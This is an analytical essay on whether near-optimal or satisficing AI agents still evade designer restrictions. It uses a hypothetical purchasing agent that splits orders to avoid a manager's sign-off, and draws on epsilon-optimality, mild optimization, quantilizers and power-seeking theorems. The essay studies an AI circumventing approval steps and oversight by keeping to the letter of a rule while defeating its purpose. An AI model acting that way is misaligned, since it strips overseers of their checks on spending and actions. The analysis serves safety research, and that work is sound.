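# Whether Agents That Only Approximately Maximize Still Circumvent Their Restrictions

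## Maximizers, restrictions and agents that fall short

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) faces several options. Each option may lead to any of several outcomes, and the agent gives every outcome a number, its utility, which measures how desirable the outcome is by the agent's own lights. The expected utility of an option is the average of those numbers, each weighted by how probable the outcome is if the agent takes that option:

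EU(option) = Σ P(outcome | option) × u(outcome)

In expected utility theory, a rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility, and an agent that always does so is an expected-utility maximizer. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind. Computer scientists adopted it, and *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes it as the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence.

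The people who build an AI system seldom manage to write everything they care about into its utility function. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a maximizer whose task is to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Designers therefore also add restrictions, such as spending limits or approval steps. These are rules or safeguards that they want the agent to respect and that its utility function does not fully reflect. A plan that defeats the purpose of a restriction is a circumvention, even if it keeps to the letter of the rule. A perfect maximizer circumvents a restriction whenever it expects that doing so will increase its utility, however slightly. No real system is a perfect maximizer, but that imperfection may not make real systems safer.

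### The purchasing agent

Suppose an AI agent buys a company's supplies, and its utility function counts the money it saves. The company requires a manager's sign-off for any order above £1,000, and the agent needs £2,700 worth of chairs. It can send the order to the manager or split it into three £900 orders that no manager sees. The best compliant plan has an expected saving of 100. The best splitting plan has an expected saving of 101, perhaps because sign-off takes a day and a supplier's discount lapses before then. The gain from circumvention, g, is the expected utility of the best circumventing plan minus that of the best compliant plan, so here g = 1.

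The expected saving of 101 already accounts for the risk of discovery. Suppose that splitting saves 102 if nobody notices, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the finance department notices and cancels the orders, leaving the agent with a saving of 2. The expected saving is then 0.99 × 102 + 0.01 × 2 = 101. A maximizer treats this gamble exactly as it would treat a certain saving of 101. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* points out that a perfectly rational agent regards two actions with equal expectations as equal, however much their variances differ. The chance of discovery deters the agent only by lowering the expected saving, and here it does not lower it enough.

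Arg-max turns such numbers into a choice by returning the option with the highest expected utility. If compliance has an expected utility of 100 and splitting has 101, it returns splitting. It would also return splitting if splitting had 100.001 or 5,000, because the result depends only on which option ranks highest, however small or large the difference.

Allowing the agent to randomize does not soften this. Let it split with probability p and comply otherwise. Its expected utility is

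100 × (1 − p) + 101 × p = 100 + p,

which is highest at p = 1. With a gain of 0.001 the expression becomes 100 + 0.001p, and that too is highest at p = 1. Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so some single option is always among the best choices, and unless two options tie exactly it is the only best choice. As g creeps from just below zero to just above it, the maximizer's probability of splitting jumps from 0 to 1.

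An agent that maximizes expected utility chooses the highest-ranked option however small its lead, but calculating expected utilities requires knowing how far apart the outcomes are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains, ordinal utilities give only the order of the options, so they can't be meaningfully averaged. To value the gamble with the finance department, one has to know how far 102 lies above 2. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when cardinal utilities, which measure these distances, exist. An agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and its preferences must not be circular. For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some gamble on those two must be exactly as good. Whatever two gambles have in common must not affect how the agent compares them. An agent that meets these conditions behaves as if it maximized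 the expectation of some utility function.

That function is unique only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Multiplying every utility in the example by a thousand raises the gain to 1,000 without changing anything about the agent. A gain can therefore be small only relative to some other difference on the same scale. If saving nothing is worth 0, g = 1 is 1 per cent of what the agent gets by complying.

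Maximizing expected utility does not in itself favor breaking rules. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) stresses that expected-utility maximization is an assumption about how an agent pursues its ends and is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes. An agent that cared enough about sign-off would comply because complying maximized its utility. If every plan that dodges the manager lost 2 points, for example, splitting would drop to 99. But designers use restrictions largely where they could not specify such a penalty or do not trust the one they specified. If the utility function leaves something out, an agent that always picks the highest-scoring plan will ignore it whenever doing so brings even a slight advantage.

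### The hope that near-optimal agents let small gains go

Real decision-makers do not compare everything they could do and choose the best option. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people perform the computations of expected utility theory in situations of any complexity. He tried out an alternative on chess, where sixteen moves in the middle of a game allow roughly 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for clearly winning positions and the moves that lead to them, he could cut the lines worth examining to fewer than 100. A player who searches this way will sometimes miss the best move. A computer program that cannot search every plan will likewise sometimes miss the best one, even if it searches on a larger scale.

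If the purchasing agent usually falls a few units short of the best possible saving, it seems likely to pass up a gain of 1, let alone 0.001.

Economics has a precedent that seems to favour this hope. In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, Roy Radner (1980) studied an industry in which firms repeatedly decide how much to produce, for a finite number of periods. Exact maximizers cannot keep up a cartel under these conditions. Each firm gains by overproducing in the last period, so restraint collapses there, which removes the reason for restraint in the period before, and so on back to the start. Radner showed that collusion can survive if firms are satisfied to get close to their best responses. In a simple version where firms care about their average profit over T periods, a one-off gain of d from cheating at the end adds only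 d/T to the average, which is within any fixed tolerance once T is large enough. The firms can therefore leave that gain alone. But an exact equilibrium also meets the looser standard, as do firms that overproduce from the first period. So the result shows only that collusion among such firms is possible.

In AI safety the hope goes by the name of mild optimization. LessWrong (2020), a forum that hosts much of the discussion, presents it as a remedy for Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimizes for it. A mild optimizer would pursue its goal in a "milder" fashion instead of maximizing a fixed objective. That is closer to a wish than a definition, and Arbital's *Mild optimization*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, makes the wish concrete with a car. Ask a mildly optimizing AI to paint one car pink and it paints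 one car pink and stops. It does not go on working at the twentieth decimal place of its score. (Arbital lists thirteen other names for the idea, "good-not-great optimization" among them, which gives some sense of how unsettled it is.)

There are reasons to expect some benefit from optimizing less hard. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four ways in which optimizing for a proxy goes wrong and holds that they tend to appear one after another as optimization grows more powerful, with the most adversarial kind last. It also compares choosing a random good-enough action to drawing an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The draw is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked every apple. The comparison assumes that bad actions are rare, and how rare splitting is among the good-enough actions depends on the agent and its options. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI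 agent designs* objects that even the milder proposals are still built around a utility function, and it aims to build agents without one.

### Two standards of good enough

"Close to optimal" has an exact version. An agent is ε-optimal (epsilon-optimal) if its expected utility is within ε of the best achievable:

EU(agent's plan) ≥ EU(best plan) − ε

The agent's slack, ε, is the amount of expected utility it can give up and still meet its standard. If the purchasing agent has a slack of 5, it needs an expected utility of at least 101 − 5 = 96. The right-hand side uses the best of all plans, including those that circumvent the restriction, so the existence of a splitting plan raises the threshold for every other plan.

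A satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold fixed in advance. Simon, who coined the term, gives the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as unsatisfactory. If offers arrive one at a time and he must answer each before seeing the next, knowing that $25,000 would be better is of no use to him. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reduces the idea to an aspiration level and a search, and notes that the level may move when the search keeps failing. It finds that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing where the probabilities are known and the best option is computable, and can do better where they are not. The paper judges the strategy by how well it serves whoever uses it, so these findings don't show what happens to a third party's rule.

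For a single fixed choice, the two standards are equivalent, and here a threshold of 96 and a slack of 5 admit the same plans. They differ when the options change. If the agent discovers a way of splitting orders that saves 150, a slack of 5 requires it to save at least 145, so the honest plan at 100 no longer qualifies. A satisficer with a threshold of 96 still accepts the honest plan.

Neither standard determines which of the acceptable plans the agent takes. That depends on the agent's selection rule, and the literature uses "satisficer" for agents with different rules. Simon's house seller takes the first offer that is good enough, while the satisficer in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) picks at random from all the acceptable options.

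### Why a capped utility function is not mild

Another approach is to keep arg-max and change the utility function so that the agent has little or nothing to gain beyond a satisfactory result. Flattening the function reduces the gain, but *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a paper on agents that learn from reward, points out that a gentler slope does not stop an agent from trying to climb it. Suppose that savings above 100 count for only a thousandth of their face value and, for the moment, that both plans are certain to deliver. Splitting is then worth 100.001, and the agent still splits even though the gain has shrunk from 1 to 0.001.

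The limiting case is a utility function with two values, 1 for success and 0 for anything else. Arbital uses the example of a pink car to show that an agent with that function need not stop when the job is done. In the example, utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the agent is never quite certain that the first car is pink. Its expected utility equals the probability of success, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If every further unit of energy raises that probability slightly, the best plan uses all the energy there is.

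The same thing happens with the purchasing agent if its utility is 1 when the chairs arrive by Friday and 0 when they do not. The manager might be on leave or might say no, so the compliant plan succeeds with probability 0.999. The splitting plan needs nobody's consent and succeeds with probability 0.9999, so the agent chooses it for a gain of 0.0009. Any approval step can go wrong from the agent's point of view, so an agent that cares only about certainty always has a reason to get rid of it.

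Flattening does help in some cases, because it makes the agent wary of gambles. In the earlier version, the finance department has a 1 per cent chance of noticing. With savings above 100 nearly worthless, splitting is worth about 99.02, so the agent complies. Discovery was the larger risk in that version, whereas the manager was the larger risk when the chairs were due on Friday. *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* suggests a function that falls once the agent has enough, which would make a certain 101 worse than a certain 100. That removes the appeal of surplus savings, but the agent still maximizes its chance of hitting its target, so it has the same reason to avoid the manager.

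Simon's model is easy to confuse with the pink-car agent because both have a two-valued pay-off, but their decision rules differ. Simon's decision-maker takes the first option it finds whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. An agent that seeks the option with the greatest chance of being satisfactory is a maximizer, whatever its utility function.

Arbital's less naive proposal puts the threshold on expected utility, so the agent may carry out any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of a pink car. This agent can be mild, since quickly painting the car is enough. But the threshold also allows a plan with a 0.99999999 chance, and it might allow a plan to build a maximizer that makes the car pink.

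### What would count as protection

Suppose the purchasing agent has a slack of 2, so it needs to save at least 99 out of a possible 101. It could comply with the rule and save 100, or break the rule by splitting the order, pay too much for delivery, and save 99.5. Both results are near-optimal, but the agent that breaks the rule is the worse optimizer, falling 1.5 short of the maximum rather than 1. The size of an agent's shortfall therefore does not show whether it fell short by complying or by losing value elsewhere.

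Anyone who argues that approximate maximizers are safer has to explain why they would fall short at circumvention and not at some other part of the task, such as keeping freight charges down. The agent's designers may have built in a preference for compliant plans when several plans are good enough. Or splitting orders may be hard to think of, so that the agent's limited search misses it. The second explanation has to be checked for the particular agent, because an agent can be poor at haggling and very good at filling in order forms. It would then overpay for every chair but still split its orders to avoid needing the manager's approval.

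## Comparing the slack with the gain

The purchasing agent loses 1 point of expected utility if it respects the sign-off rule. A slack of 5 allows that loss, but a slack of 0.1 is too small for the agent to respect the rule every time. An agent that randomizes may still ask the manager some of the time, so the exact result concerns p, the probability that the agent circumvents the restriction.

### The bound for a single decision

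If the agent splits with probability p, its expected utility is at most 100 + p × g, the value of complying plus p times the gain. To be ε-optimal it needs at least 101 − ε, which is the same as 100 + g − ε. It can reach that figure only if p × g is at least g − ε. Dividing by g gives the lowest probability of splitting that still meets the standard:

p ≥ 1 − ε/g (when g is greater than ε)

With g = 1 and a slack of 0.1, the agent must split with probability at least 0.9. With a slack of 0.5, the minimum is 0.5. Once the slack reaches 1, the minimum is zero, so an agent with a slack of 2 may split with any probability from 0 to 1.

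The agent loses g when it complies, and it complies with probability 1 − p, so its average loss is (1 − p) × g. That loss cannot exceed the slack, ε. If splitting gained 900 instead of 1, an agent with a slack of 0.5 could ask for sign-off with a probability of at most 1 in 1,800.

Waste elsewhere in the task uses up slack, so a clumsier agent has less room to comply while meeting the same standard. Suppose the agent has a slack of 0.5 but overpays for freight by 0.3 whichever plan it follows. Only 0.2 is left for compliance, so the minimum probability of splitting rises from 0.5 to 0.8. In general, if the agent wastes w regardless of its plan, the bound becomes p ≥ 1 − (ε − w)/g.

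A stricter standard rules out even occasional compliance. *On the Complexity of Approximating a Nash Equilibrium*, a paper on computing solutions to games, notes that an exact optimizer randomizes only among optimal actions. One can relax this by requiring either the average to be within ε of the best, as above, or every action the agent might take to be within ε of the best. Under the second version, an agent with a slack of 0.5 must always split, because the honest plan falls 1 short.

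Anyone who applies the bound needs to estimate g, which depends on the best circumvention available to the agent rather than the best one its designers have thought of. Suppose the company's auditors know that the agent's slack is 0.1 and that one way to split orders gains 1. They can conclude that the agent circumvents the rule with a probability of at least 0.9, since any better method they missed would only raise that figure. If the slack is larger than every gain they know of, they can conclude much less, because the agent may have found a more profitable method and so may not be free to comply.

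The bound also shows that calling an agent approximate means little. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's *Multiagent Systems* (2009) points out that computers generally represent real numbers only approximately, so even methods for computing "exact" solutions to games usually find approximate ones, with an ε of around 10⁻¹⁶ or less. A purchasing agent with an ε of 10⁻¹⁶ is not a perfect maximizer, but it splits its orders with a probability of at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

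### Permission without requirement

The bound gives only the minimum probability of splitting. Raising the slack from 0.5 to 5 lowers that minimum from 0.5 to 0, but the maximum stays at 1, because an exact maximizer always splits and its shortfall of zero is within any slack. No amount of slack can therefore guarantee compliance. The agent will circumvent the restriction at least some of the time if the slack is smaller than the gain, but may or may not do so if the slack is larger.

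According to Arbital, a theory of mild optimization should supply a "mildness parameter", a setting that designers can adjust to make an agent optimize less hard. Raising ε only adds to the plans from which the agent's selection rule may choose, so it need not make the agent optimize less hard.

People do let small gains go, and a voting experiment suggests how they use this slack. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, a book on what economic theory can explain, discusses the experiment, which Palfrey and Levine published in 2007. Participants decided whether to vote, given the cost of voting and their chance of deciding the result. Exact maximizers would vote only when the expected gain exceeded the cost. Participants made more mistakes when they had less to lose by them, as the hope about near-optimal agents would predict. But some voted when they should have abstained and others abstained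 when they should have voted, so their tolerance for small losses did not push them all towards the same choice.

Game theory offers a second way to understand why slack leaves behaviour open. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε that way. Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, note that an exact equilibrium of one game is an ε-equilibrium of any game with nearly the same payoffs. The same holds for an agent deciding alone. Suppose the agent has a slack of 2, and we add 1 to the value of the honest plan and subtract 1 from the value of splitting. The honest plan is now worth 101 and splitting is worth 100, so an exact maximizer of the altered values complies. An agent with a slack of 2 may therefore act like a maximizer that cares a little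 about sign-off, one that does not care at all, or one that slightly prefers to avoid the manager.

### Slack below the best plan and fixed thresholds

So far the slack has been a fixed number of points below the best plan. Designers might instead ask for a result within 10 per cent of the best, or for a saving of at least 90, whatever the best plan would save. The honest plan meets all three standards when it saves 100 and splitting saves 101. The table gives the minimum probability of splitting under each standard as the saving from splitting rises and the saving from the honest plan stays at 100.

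| Best splitting plan saves | Within 5 points of the best | Within 10 per cent of the best | At least 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0 |

If splitting saves 1,000, an agent that must come within 10 per cent of the best needs an expected saving of at least 900. The honest plan alone falls far short of that, so the agent can use it only occasionally. The 10 per cent standard is somewhat more forgiving than the 5-point one because the permitted shortfall grows with the best result. It lets the agent always use the honest plan until splitting saves about 111, and it never requires a probability of splitting above 0.9. But under both standards, the honest plan stops being good enough on its own because splitting saves more, even though the agent was not supposed to split.

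As an agent becomes more capable, it will probably find more profitable ways around a rule. Slack that was once at least as large as the gain may then be too small, even if nobody has changed a setting.

A fixed threshold avoids that problem but has a different weakness. Suppose that suppliers raise their prices, so that the best honest plan saves only 85 and the best splitting plan saves 91. An agent that must save at least 90 can no longer meet its target honestly. For a threshold t that lies between the values of the two plans, the minimum probability of splitting is

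p ≥ (t − value of the best compliant plan) / g

which here is (90 − 85)/6, or about 0.83. (Setting t at ε below the best plan gives the earlier bound again.) An agent with a slack of 10 would need only 81 in the same market, so it could still use the honest plan.

The choice between the two therefore depends on which plan's value is more likely to vary. A company that knows from its past records what honest purchasing achieves can set a threshold safely below that figure, though it would have to accept that the agent may do a mediocre job in a good year. If honest results vary a lot and the profit from splitting does not, a slack below the best plan leaves more room for compliance.

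### The scale on which ε is measured

A slack of 0.5 has no meaning without a unit. If the agent counts its savings in pounds and splitting gains £1, a slack of 0.5 gives a minimum probability of 0.5. If it counts in pence, the gain is 100, and a slack of 0.5 gives a minimum of 0.995. The bound depends only on the ratio ε/g, so changing the unit means converting the slack too.

Setting the slack as a percentage avoids this problem, but its effect then depends on where the scale's zero is. In the earlier case, splitting saves 1,000 and the honest plan saves 100. If the designers count the money left in the budget instead of the money saved, every plan's value rises by, say, 10,000, so splitting is worth 11,000 and the honest plan 10,100. "Within 10 per cent of the best" now means at least 9,900, so the honest plan qualifies, as does a plan that saves nothing. An exact maximizer would choose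 the same plan on either scale, but an agent with a 10 per cent slack would have quite different options.

Designers can deal with both problems by fixing the scale with two reference outcomes and expressing the slack as a share of the distance between them. For the purchasing agent, saving nothing might be 0 and the best compliant plan 100. It's better if neither reference outcome involves a circumvention. If the upper one were the best plan of any kind, a new way of splitting orders would stretch the scale and change how much money a given slack represents.

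The shape of the utility function also matters. The capped function described earlier shrinks the gain from 1 to 0.001. An exact maximizer still splits, but an agent with a slack of 0.01, which previously had to split with a probability of at least 0.99, may now either comply or split.

Changing the date at which an agent values a gain can have the same effect as changing the unit. Mailath and colleagues show this with a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. When the players repeat the game a known number of times and discount later payoffs, exact maximizers defect in every round.

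Now suppose that both players cooperate until someone defects, and defect from then on. If they do not discount too heavily, the only profitable deviation is to defect in the last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate. This gains 1 in that round. With a discount factor of 0.99 per round, a gain of 1 that is 230 rounds away is worth just under 0.1 at the start. Players with a slack of 0.1 who value everything from the start can therefore forgo this gain, and cooperation throughout is an ε-equilibrium. But if they value the gain when the last round arrives, it is worth 1. By that measure, the only equilibrium for any slack below 1 is to defect in every round.

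A purchasing agent that discounts the future could be in the same position. Splitting an order next year might be worth 0.1 to it now and 1 when the order falls due. A slack of 0.5 covers the gain today but not on the day, so the designers also need to say when the agent is to compare the two. (Counting the slack over an agent's whole working life raises further difficulties.)

### Small losses in economics

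Roy Radner's 1980 study of cartels, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, shows that collusion can survive in long-lived industries, but that all the equilibria are close to the competitive one if there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime. So how much collusion a tolerance for small losses allows depends on the number of firms and how long the industry lasts. Mailath and colleagues add that in a finite game of fixed length, a small enough tolerance, ε, always restores the result for exact equilibrium. Radner gets cooperation with an arbitrarily small ε because he lets the number of periods grow fast enough as ε falls.

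Economists have also used tolerance for small losses to explain perfect competition, the opposite of a cartel. In the textbook account, each firm ignores the effect of its own output on the market price. Vienneau (2013), in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*, a blog post about Radner's theorem, observes that such a firm's decisions can only be approximately optimal. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* gives the example of a small wheat trader who could raise the price very slightly by holding back some wheat, but doesn't bother for the sake of a few cents. Competitive firms like this pass up a small gain from producing less, whereas the firms in Radner's cartel pass up a small gain from producing more.

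The same book gives a numerical example from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The standard prediction for selfish players is that the first will offer about $0.05, but in experiments many offered $5.00. Fudenberg and Levine calculated in 1997 that players lost an average of $0.99 per game by not choosing their best responses. With ε set at $0.99, offers of $5.00 and $0.05 are both compatible with approximate equilibrium. According to the book, approximate equilibrium "makes too many predictions". The book also notes that the same average loss may mean that a player always loses a little or occasionally loses a lot.

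Shoham and Leyton-Brown construct a game in which ignoring a tiny gain leaves both players much worse off. Each player receives 1, and the first could gain ε/2 by switching to another action. The second player would then want to switch too, and each would receive 500. Because the first player ignores the gain of ε/2, both stay at 1. An agent that decides alone cannot lose 499 in this way, since by definition its expected utility stays within ε of the best. But its utility function does not measure everything that matters to the company, and whatever it leaves out can still change a lot.

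George Akerlof and Janet Yellen (1985) built a theory of recessions on that kind of gap. In *A Near-Rational Model of the Business Cycle, with Wage and Price Inertia*, they call behaviour near-rational if the person or firm would gain very little by maximizing instead. In their model, firms set their own prices and wages. When the money supply changes, some firms adjust fully and the others change nothing. The firms that change nothing lose little, because profit is nearly flat around its maximum. A pricing error one tenth the size reduces profit by roughly one hundredth as much. But the effect on total output and employment is roughly proportional to the change in the money supply, so a modest shock can cause a noticeable recession while costing each inactive firm almost nothing.

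*Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* extends the argument to competitive markets. In a fully classical economy, a shift in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms follow the near-rational policy of hiring and producing more whenever demand rises, shifts in demand change output as well.

Akerlof and Yellen's reasoning suggests that a near-optimal agent can most easily obey restrictions that keep it close to its ideal choice. Suppose the company replaces the sign-off rule with a firm cap on the size of an order, and the agent's losses grow with the square of the distance between the cap and its ideal order. If the agent loses 1 point under a cap £100 below the ideal, it loses 0.01 under a cap £10 below and 9 under a cap £300 below. An agent with a slack of 2 can obey either of the first two caps, but has to break the third with a probability of at least 0.78.

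The sign-off rule is different because splitting an order is not a slight variation on asking the manager, so there is no general reason to expect the gain from splitting to be small. A small gain also wouldn't make the consequences small. If the agent splits the chair order, the company loses its check on £2,700 of spending, whether the agent gains 1 or 0.001.

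## Selection rules that ignore the restriction

If the purchasing agent's slack is at least as large as its gain from splitting, asking the manager and splitting the order can both be good enough, and the selection rule determines which one the agent does. Most shortfalls in real systems are unrelated to the restriction. An agent may choose at random, make a mistake, misjudge the value of its plans or stop searching too soon. In each case, we can use simple arithmetic to calculate how often the agent splits the order.

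### Random choice

Suppose the agent knows ten plans that are good enough. Nine split the order in different ways and save 101 each, and one complies with the restriction and saves 100. If the agent picks a plan uniformly at random, as some satisficers do, it splits the order 90 per cent of the time. With k splitting plans and m compliant ones, the rate is k/(k + m). This rate doesn't depend on how much splitting saves, provided it saves enough. If splitting saved 99 and that was still good enough, the agent would split just as often, whereas a maximizer would comply. *Embedded Agency* compared random choice to drawing from a heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, but in this example nine of the ten plans are rotten.

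The 90 per cent figure also depends on how the agent lists its options. If it tosses a coin to decide whether to split, and only then picks one of the nine ways, it splits 50 per cent of the time. Both procedures choose at random, so a designer who relies on randomness has to know how the agent represents its plans.

More slack can make the agent split more often. Suppose the nine splitting plans save 93, 94 and so on up to 101, and the compliant plan still saves 100. With a slack of 0.5, only the best splitting plan qualifies, so the agent always splits. With a slack of 1, three plans qualify and two of them are splits, so the rate is 67 per cent. With a slack of 8, all ten qualify and the rate rises to 90 per cent. More slack would lower the rate again if there were many mediocre ways to comply. If thirty more plans get the manager's sign-off but overpay for freight, saving between 85 and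 92, a slack of 16 admits every plan and the agent splits in only 9 cases out of 40.

### Mistakes and misjudged values

Now take an agent that picks the plan with the highest expected utility 95 per cent of the time and errs at random otherwise. It splits at least 95 per cent of the time, because it splits whenever it doesn't err. If its errors are uniform choices from the ten plans, nine errors in ten are splits as well, and the total is 99.5 per cent. (Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a rule ε-greedy. That ε is the probability of a random choice, not an amount of utility.)

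An agent like this can fall far short of the maximum and still never comply. Suppose each error is ordering no chairs, which saves nothing. The expected saving is then 0.95 × 101 = 95.95, which is 5.05 below the maximum. That shortfall is five times what the agent would lose by asking the manager every time, but all of it comes from failing to order chairs.

Errors may also depend on the stakes. Under Boltzmann choice, an agent picks each plan with a probability proportional to e^(EU/T), where the temperature T sets how erratic it is. With one compliant and one splitting plan,

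P(split) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

With a gain of 1, this comes to 73 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 52 per cent at a temperature of 10. Raising the temperature further brings the rate closer to 50 per cent, but never below it while the gain is positive.

Estimation noise has much the same effect. Suppose the agent always takes the plan that looks best, but its estimate of each plan's value contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1, so

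P(split) = Φ(g / (10 × √2))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With g = 1, the agent splits about 53 per cent of the time. With g = 20, it splits about 92 per cent of the time.

Assuming independent errors understates how often the agent circumvents the restriction. If it misjudges the price of chairs, it makes the same mistake for both plans, and the mistake cancels out when it compares them. Suppose each estimate still has a standard deviation of 10, but 99 per cent of the variance comes from errors common to both plans. The rate then rises from 53 to 76 per cent, although the agent is no better at predicting how much it will save.

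The table compares these rules when there is one compliant plan that saves 100 and every splitting plan saves 101.

| Selection rule | Splits with one splitting plan | Splits with nine splitting plans |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice | 50% | 90% |
| Best plan 95% of the time, uniform choice otherwise | 97.5% | 99.5% |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 10 | 52% | 91% |
| Best of the noisy estimates, standard deviation 10 | 53% | 91% |

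Heavy noise reduces circumvention to about half when there is a single splitting plan. It hardly helps when there are nine, because the agent has nine chances to overrate a splitting plan and only one to overrate the honest plan. Noise biased against splitting would protect the rule, for example if the agent regularly undervalued splitting by 5 points. But the protection would then come from the bias, and the designers would need some reason to expect a bias in that direction.

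### Searches that stop early

An agent that never thinks of splitting the order can't choose to split it. Suppose the agent generates plans at random and takes the best one it has found, and one plan in a thousand is a profitable way to split the order. After 100 plans, it has about a 10 per cent chance of having found such a plan. The chance rises to 63 per cent after 1,000 plans and 99.995 per cent after 10,000. The agent is therefore kept from splitting the order only until it finds a way to do so, and a faster computer or one split order in the company's records can lead it to one. Deliberately capping the number of plans it generates gives a design related to the quantilizer.

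The video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player collects keys, swords and other items in a temple full of traps, provides a clear example of such a limit. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* points out that DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever rewards the items carry. If an algorithm can find its way to a sword in a nearby room, swapping the rewards for the key and the sword can make it leave the first room. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much more widely, should be even easier to redirect. Turner and Tadepalli attributed the harmlessness of the reinforcement-learning agents of 2022 to limits like DQN's and did not expect those limits to last.

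A search limit also has to affect the right plans. If an agent knows only twenty plans and eighteen of them are splits, the earlier calculations still apply to those twenty.

### Retargetable decision rules

None of the rules in the table would treat the honest plan differently if it were a tenth way of splitting the order with the same expected saving. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, worked out the consequences of this property.

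Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, which is roughly the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. An agent that stays switched on can still bring about many outcomes, so staying on is optimal for most reward functions. A year later, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that optimality was not essential. A decision procedure only needs to be retargetable, meaning that changing its utility function or some other parameter can steer it to different outcomes.

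Turner's illustration is a robot that picks a cherry, an apple or a banana. Let A be the set containing only the cherry and B the set containing the apple and the banana. If the cherry is worth 10, the apple 5 and the banana 0, a robot that maximizes utility picks the cherry. Swapping the utilities of the cherry and the apple makes it pick the apple, and swapping those of the cherry and the banana makes it pick the banana. Each utility function that leads to the cherry thus has two rearrangements that lead to something in B.

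To make this general, let p(X | θ) be the probability that the agent picks an outcome in the set X when its parameter is θ. The orbit of θ consists of all its rearrangements, such as the six ways of assigning 10, 5 and 0 to the three fruits. A rule is retargetable from A to B if there is a rearrangement φ such that

whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), p(B | φ·θ) > p(A | φ·θ)

Turner and Tadepalli prove that if n rearrangements do this, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A. They require that the rearranged settings be permissible inputs and that no two rearrangements lead to the same setting. Each setting that favours A then yields n settings that favour B, and the conditions ensure that the proof counts none of these twice.

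The next table gives the probability that the robot picks the apple or the banana under each of three rules. The satisficer picks at random among the fruits worth at least 3.

| Utility of the cherry | Rearrangements | Maximizer | Boltzmann, temperature 1 | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 1 |

The maximizer and the Boltzmann chooser favour the larger set in four of the six rearrangements. The satisficer favours it in only two and is evenly split in the other four, because whenever the cherry is good enough, exactly one other fruit is too. Turner and Tadepalli state in their caption that every rule strictly favours the larger set in two-thirds of the rearrangements, but their own entries for the satisficer give one-third. The theorem still holds for the satisficer because it compares only strict preferences,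 and the satisficer favours the larger set in two rearrangements and the cherry in none.

The ties matter less when results are averaged. Over the six rearrangements, every rule in the table picks the apple or the banana with an average probability of two-thirds, because a rule based only on utilities cannot favour one fruit once each fruit has been assigned each utility equally often. For ten certain outcomes, nine of which involve splitting, the average probability of choosing to split would be 90 per cent under any such rule, whether it is a perfect maximizer or a coin-tossing satisficer.

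### What the theorem covers

The general result applies to every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If such a rule gives the honest plan a 30 per cent chance, swapping the utilities of the honest plan and a splitting plan gives the splitting plan that 30 per cent chance instead. Satisficers meet this condition because they compare each plan's expected utility with a threshold, and Boltzmann choice meets it because it weights each plan by its expected utility. An agent that always takes the worst plan also meets it. Mixing such rules does not avoid the result, since a procedure that alternates between satisficing and Boltzmann choice still depends only on expected utilities.

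A quantilizer ranks the plans in a base distribution by expected utility and samples from the top fraction. If the base distribution is uniform, every plan starts with the same weight and only utility separates them, so the theorem applies. The reason to use a base distribution that gives more weight to honest plans is that it can break this symmetry.

The result does not apply to an agent that imitates the company's human buyers. It asks for sign-off because they do, and changing its utility function does not change its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli give a simpler example, a "stubborn" rule that always picks the outcome in the smaller set. But ignoring utility is not enough to exempt a rule from the theorem. A rule that picks an outcome at random also ignores utility, and it is more likely to pick from the larger set whatever the utility function. The imitator is exempt because the behaviour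 it copies favours the honest plan. It can still be retargeted through its training data, since training it on buyers who split their orders will produce an agent that splits orders.

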